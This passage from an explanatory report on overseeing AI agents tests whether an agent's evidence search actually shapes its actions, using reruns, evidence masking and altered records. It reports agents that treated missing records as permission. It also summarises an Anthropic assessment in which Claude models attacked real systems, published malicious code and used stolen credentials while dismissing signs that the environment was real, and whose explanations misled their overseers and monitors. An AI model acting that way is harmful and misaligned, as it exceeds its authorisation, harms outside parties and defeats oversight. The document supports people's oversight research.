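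Contradictory evidence had a larger effect. In 22 of the cases, the researchers changed a record so that it ruled the action out, and the rate at which agents acted was 55 to 70 points lower than with the original record. The queries were therefore not entirely performative, since the agents often changed course when a record ruled the action out. In many runs, though, they treated a missing record as permission.

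Two further changes showed that the amount of searching is weak evidence of real investigation. When the researchers added irrelevant records to the material, the agents made about one more query per run, with no clear change in how often they acted. When the requester made the conflicting claim that the missing record had already passed a check, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, so the claim restrained them more than the missing record alone did.

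#### Hiding evidence as the agent finds it

Kwok and colleagues also tried masking evidence as the agent uncovered it. Whenever a tool call exposed a new object on the path, the agent received a notice of restricted access instead of the contents. In a trial of 55 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, masking changed only two of the 17 diagnoses that were correct and supported without it, and none of the three that were correct but unsupported.

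This may mean that the agent barely needed most of the evidence it inspected, but an unchanged answer has other possible explanations. The sample is also small, and 17 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 36 percent.

Hiding a file the agent used may not change its fix, mainly because other evidence can be enough. In the shop's code, the agent can learn that discount codes are upper-case from the table in `discounts.py`. It might learn the same thing from the codes in `test_discounts.py`. Hiding either file would leave the fix unchanged, even if the agent used both. The overseer would have to hide both files, or change the codes in both, to find out whether the fix depended on that fact.

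A changed answer can also mislead, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Sam-Bodden repeated one part of the experiment on what an agent needs once it knows where to edit. The second run used identical prompts and a temperature of 0, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible. The model solved 25 of 70 tasks the first time and 23 the second, and six tasks (about 9 percent) had different outcomes.

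At that rate, rerunning 17 diagnoses with nothing hidden would change about 1.5 of them, close to the two that changed with masking. The comparison is rough, since Sam-Bodden checked whether fixes passed their tests, while Kwok and colleagues counted changes in the named cause. But the masking trial included no repeated runs without masking, so both changes could be due to chance. Sam-Bodden's model also wrote each fix in one go. An agent that makes dozens of choices has more opportunities to diverge between runs, so its rate could be higher.

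### Rerunning from a single step

The most precise test restarts the agent at the step in question, which keeps everything before that step the same. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, analyses what these reruns can establish. The analysis uses an artificial four-step process, not a live agent, so the right answers are known in advance:

1. The first step has no effect on the outcome.
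2. The second step retrieves a value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. The third step has no effect on the outcome.
4. The fourth step acts on the retrieved value, copying it 90 percent of the time and reversing it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the value acted on. If both are 1 in the original run, the outcome is 1.

Mahale first redraws one step and reruns all the later ones. Redrawing the retrieval, which is the decisive step, lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the first step, which does nothing, also lowers it to 0.5, because the retrieval that follows gets a new random value too. By this measure, the two steps look equally important.

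Reusing the original run's random numbers in the later steps solves that problem. The two useless steps then have an effect of exactly zero, but sometimes the retrieval does too. In the one run in ten where the fourth step reverses the value, retrieving a 1 leads to acting on a 0 and vice versa. The average is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval seems not to matter even though it determined both values.

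A zero is also meaningless if the model makes the same choice every time the overseer redraws the step, because then the rerun hasn't changed anything. Mahale therefore recommends recording the original random numbers and how often redrawing produced a different choice.

An overseer of a commercial model usually can't control its random numbers. A simpler remedy is to compare altered reruns with unaltered reruns from the same step, instead of with the original run. In Mahale's process, unaltered reruns from the first step average 0.5, the same as altered ones, so the useless step correctly gets an effect of zero. Unaltered reruns from the retrieval keep its value of 1 and average 0.95. Reruns that redraw the value average 0.5, so the retrieval has an effect of −0.45.

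The overseer also has to choose what to change. Redrawing the step where the agent decided to search for `clean_code` tests whether that decision mattered. To identify performative search, the overseer needs to know whether the finding mattered, and can test this by keeping the search but changing what it returns.

### Models that discounted what they found

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic used reruns to investigate break-ins by Claude models. The models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

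In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its consideration of weaker evidence was therefore close to performative. In several places, the model noted signs of the real internet, then reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

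Inability explains this less well than it explains the misdiagnosed organisms. When Anthropic showed individual tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding conversation, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence, at least outside the task.

Judging an investigation by a single run can be misleading. In one run, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet. When it later realised its mistake, it immediately stopped its attack. That transcript looks like a successful investigation, but in most of Anthropic's reruns the model continued the attack.

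Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it significantly less often.

The models' explanations misled Anthropic at first. In July it reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on those explanations. New automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

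Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the incidents. Its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to conduct its own investigation.

### A workable test

An overseer could combine these methods to test one search at a time. No published study appears to have applied the full set of controls to a coding agent. In the shop, suppose the agent opens `gift_cards.py`, sees that gift-card codes are upper-case, and then edits `clean_code` to convert all input to capitals. To find out whether the contents of `gift_cards.py` mattered, the overseer could take these steps:

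1. **Check the log.** If the agent never received the contents of the file, they can't have affected the edit, and no rerun is necessary.
2. **Choose the action and the finding in advance.** The action here is the edit to `clean_code`. The finding that should prevent it is that gift-card codes contain lower-case letters, because the edit would then break them.
3. **Run a baseline.** The overseer restores the repository and the context as they stood just before the agent received the file, then restarts the agent many times without changing anything.
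4. **Change the finding.** The overseer restarts the agent equally often with lower-case gift-card codes. The change should cover every file that contains the codes, or the agent might learn the old fact elsewhere.
5. **Make an irrelevant change.** In a third set of runs, the overseer changes something harmless in `gift_cards.py`, such as the names of the card designs. If this also alters the agent's edits, the agent may be reacting to any unfamiliar text.
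6. **Check that the model understands.** In a new conversation, the overseer shows the same model the altered file and the planned edit, and asks whether the edit is safe.

The overseer should count the agent's first edit in each run, not its final fix. Otherwise the agent could change its edit after a failing test, and the change would be wrongly attributed to the file.

Here are three invented sets of results, with 20 runs per condition:

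| Nothing changed | Irrelevant change | Lower-case codes | Model sees the danger when asked | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 make the edit | 17 | 5 | Yes | The finding mattered |
| 18 make the edit | 17 | 17 | Yes | Performative for this finding, unless the old fact survived elsewhere |
| 18 make the edit | 17 | 17 | No | The model probably couldn't use the evidence |

Twenty runs per condition are enough to detect only large effects. If about 90 percent of runs make the edit in both conditions, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points requires about 70 runs per condition.

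If lower-case codes don't change the agent's edit, the overseer can strengthen the evidence in stages, as Anthropic did. The next version of the file might include a comment that gift-card codes are case-sensitive, and the one after that might warn explicitly that converting them to upper case breaks them. An agent that changes its edit only after the explicit warning does respond to evidence, but it would probably miss subtler signs in real code.

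These reruns take too much compute to use on every file an agent opens. They make most sense when a mistake would be serious and the log already gives reason for doubt, such as when the agent described its fix in detail before opening the file that was supposed to justify it.
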